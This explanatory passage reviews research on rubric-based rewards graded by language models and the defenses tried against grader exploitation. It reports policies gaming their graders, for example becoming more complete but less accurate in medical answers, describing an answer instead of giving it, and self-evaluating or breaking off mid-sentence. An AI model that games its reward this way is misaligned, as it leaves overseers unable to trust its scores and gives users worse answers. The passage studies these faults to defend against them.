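A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still train a worse policy. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the medical policy trained with the stronger grader to the model it started from. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy's answers had changed as follows:

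| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics may help explain this result. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers did not rebalance the rubrics and train again, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

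The panel's preference without a rubric isn't a definitive measure of quality either, since it also comes from language models. But a reward that makes medical answers more complete but less accurate is a serious problem, even if the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

### Defenses

A stronger grader helps most against grading mistakes. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the policy trained with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B kept improving and reached 0.316. The stronger grader also roughly halved the decline in overall medical quality, but it could not supply criteria missing from the rubric.

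Developers can also retrain a grader on human verdicts. In one study, He and colleagues had people check answers against rubrics and explain each verdict, then trained Llama 4 Maverick on the results. Its F1 score against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. They report that the retrained grader was harder to exploit, but support this with examples rather than a measured rate of exploitation.

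Extra grading criteria can stop a model from using a known trick to raise its score. He and colleagues added criteria against self-evaluation and against answers that break off mid-sentence, and report that these solved the problem in their experiments. In Viswanathan's early runs, the policy sometimes described the answer it would give instead of giving it. The researchers then required, in every checklist, that the answer address the request directly, without excess or off-topic material.

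Criteria are harder to write for faults that nobody has seen yet. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the model-written criteria about likely mistakes, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting a model's most important mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. Adding more negative criteria may therefore not fix the imbalance Mahmoud and colleagues found unless the new criteria are better.

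Changing how rubric criteria count toward the reward may shorten answers. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from exam statistics that models how test items differ, for instance in difficulty. The method's best version scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary rubric training in the main comparison, though the gains nearly vanished with some other policies. Its answers were consistently shorter, by 11% to 48% on average depending on the policy.

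When developers can't prevent exploitation, they can try to stop training before the exploitation does much harm. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop that needs no outside grader. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference between the likelihoods with and without the rubric shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training grader's score kept rising until the end or close to it.

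### What people still contribute

One advantage of model-written rubrics and grades is that they don't require human labels. Viswanathan and colleagues used them to grade answers to 130,000 instructions in about four days on eight graphics processors. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit. A model grader also applies the same written standard to every answer, whereas human labelers often disagree. Developers can read and correct a rubric, which they can't do with a reward model's single number.

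These systems still rely on human work, but at different points. He et al. used thousands of expert-written rubrics to train the model that wrote the rest, and they trained the grader on human verdicts on answers to about 19,000 prompts. Gunjal et al.'s best model-written rubrics depended on reference answers. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model that writes its own rubric could earn more reward by writing a few trivial criteria, so the paper also grades answers against a separate rubric from an existing dataset.

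Using models as the rubric writer, grader and final evaluator is risky because errors that all three share can go unnoticed. The two graders in Mahmoud's study differed greatly in accuracy but failed in the same ways, so switching to another model may reduce the errors without revealing what kind they are. A criterion missing from the rubric is even harder to notice, because every grader that uses the rubric will overlook the same fault.

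People can share blind spots too. Labelers, for example, rewarded copied summaries and unfounded confidence. Models can also reveal one another's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found the decline in medical answers by asking the same panel of models to judge without the rubric. But when the panel's verdicts with and without the rubric conflict, doctors need to check the medical claims, because another model's opinion can't settle which verdict is right.
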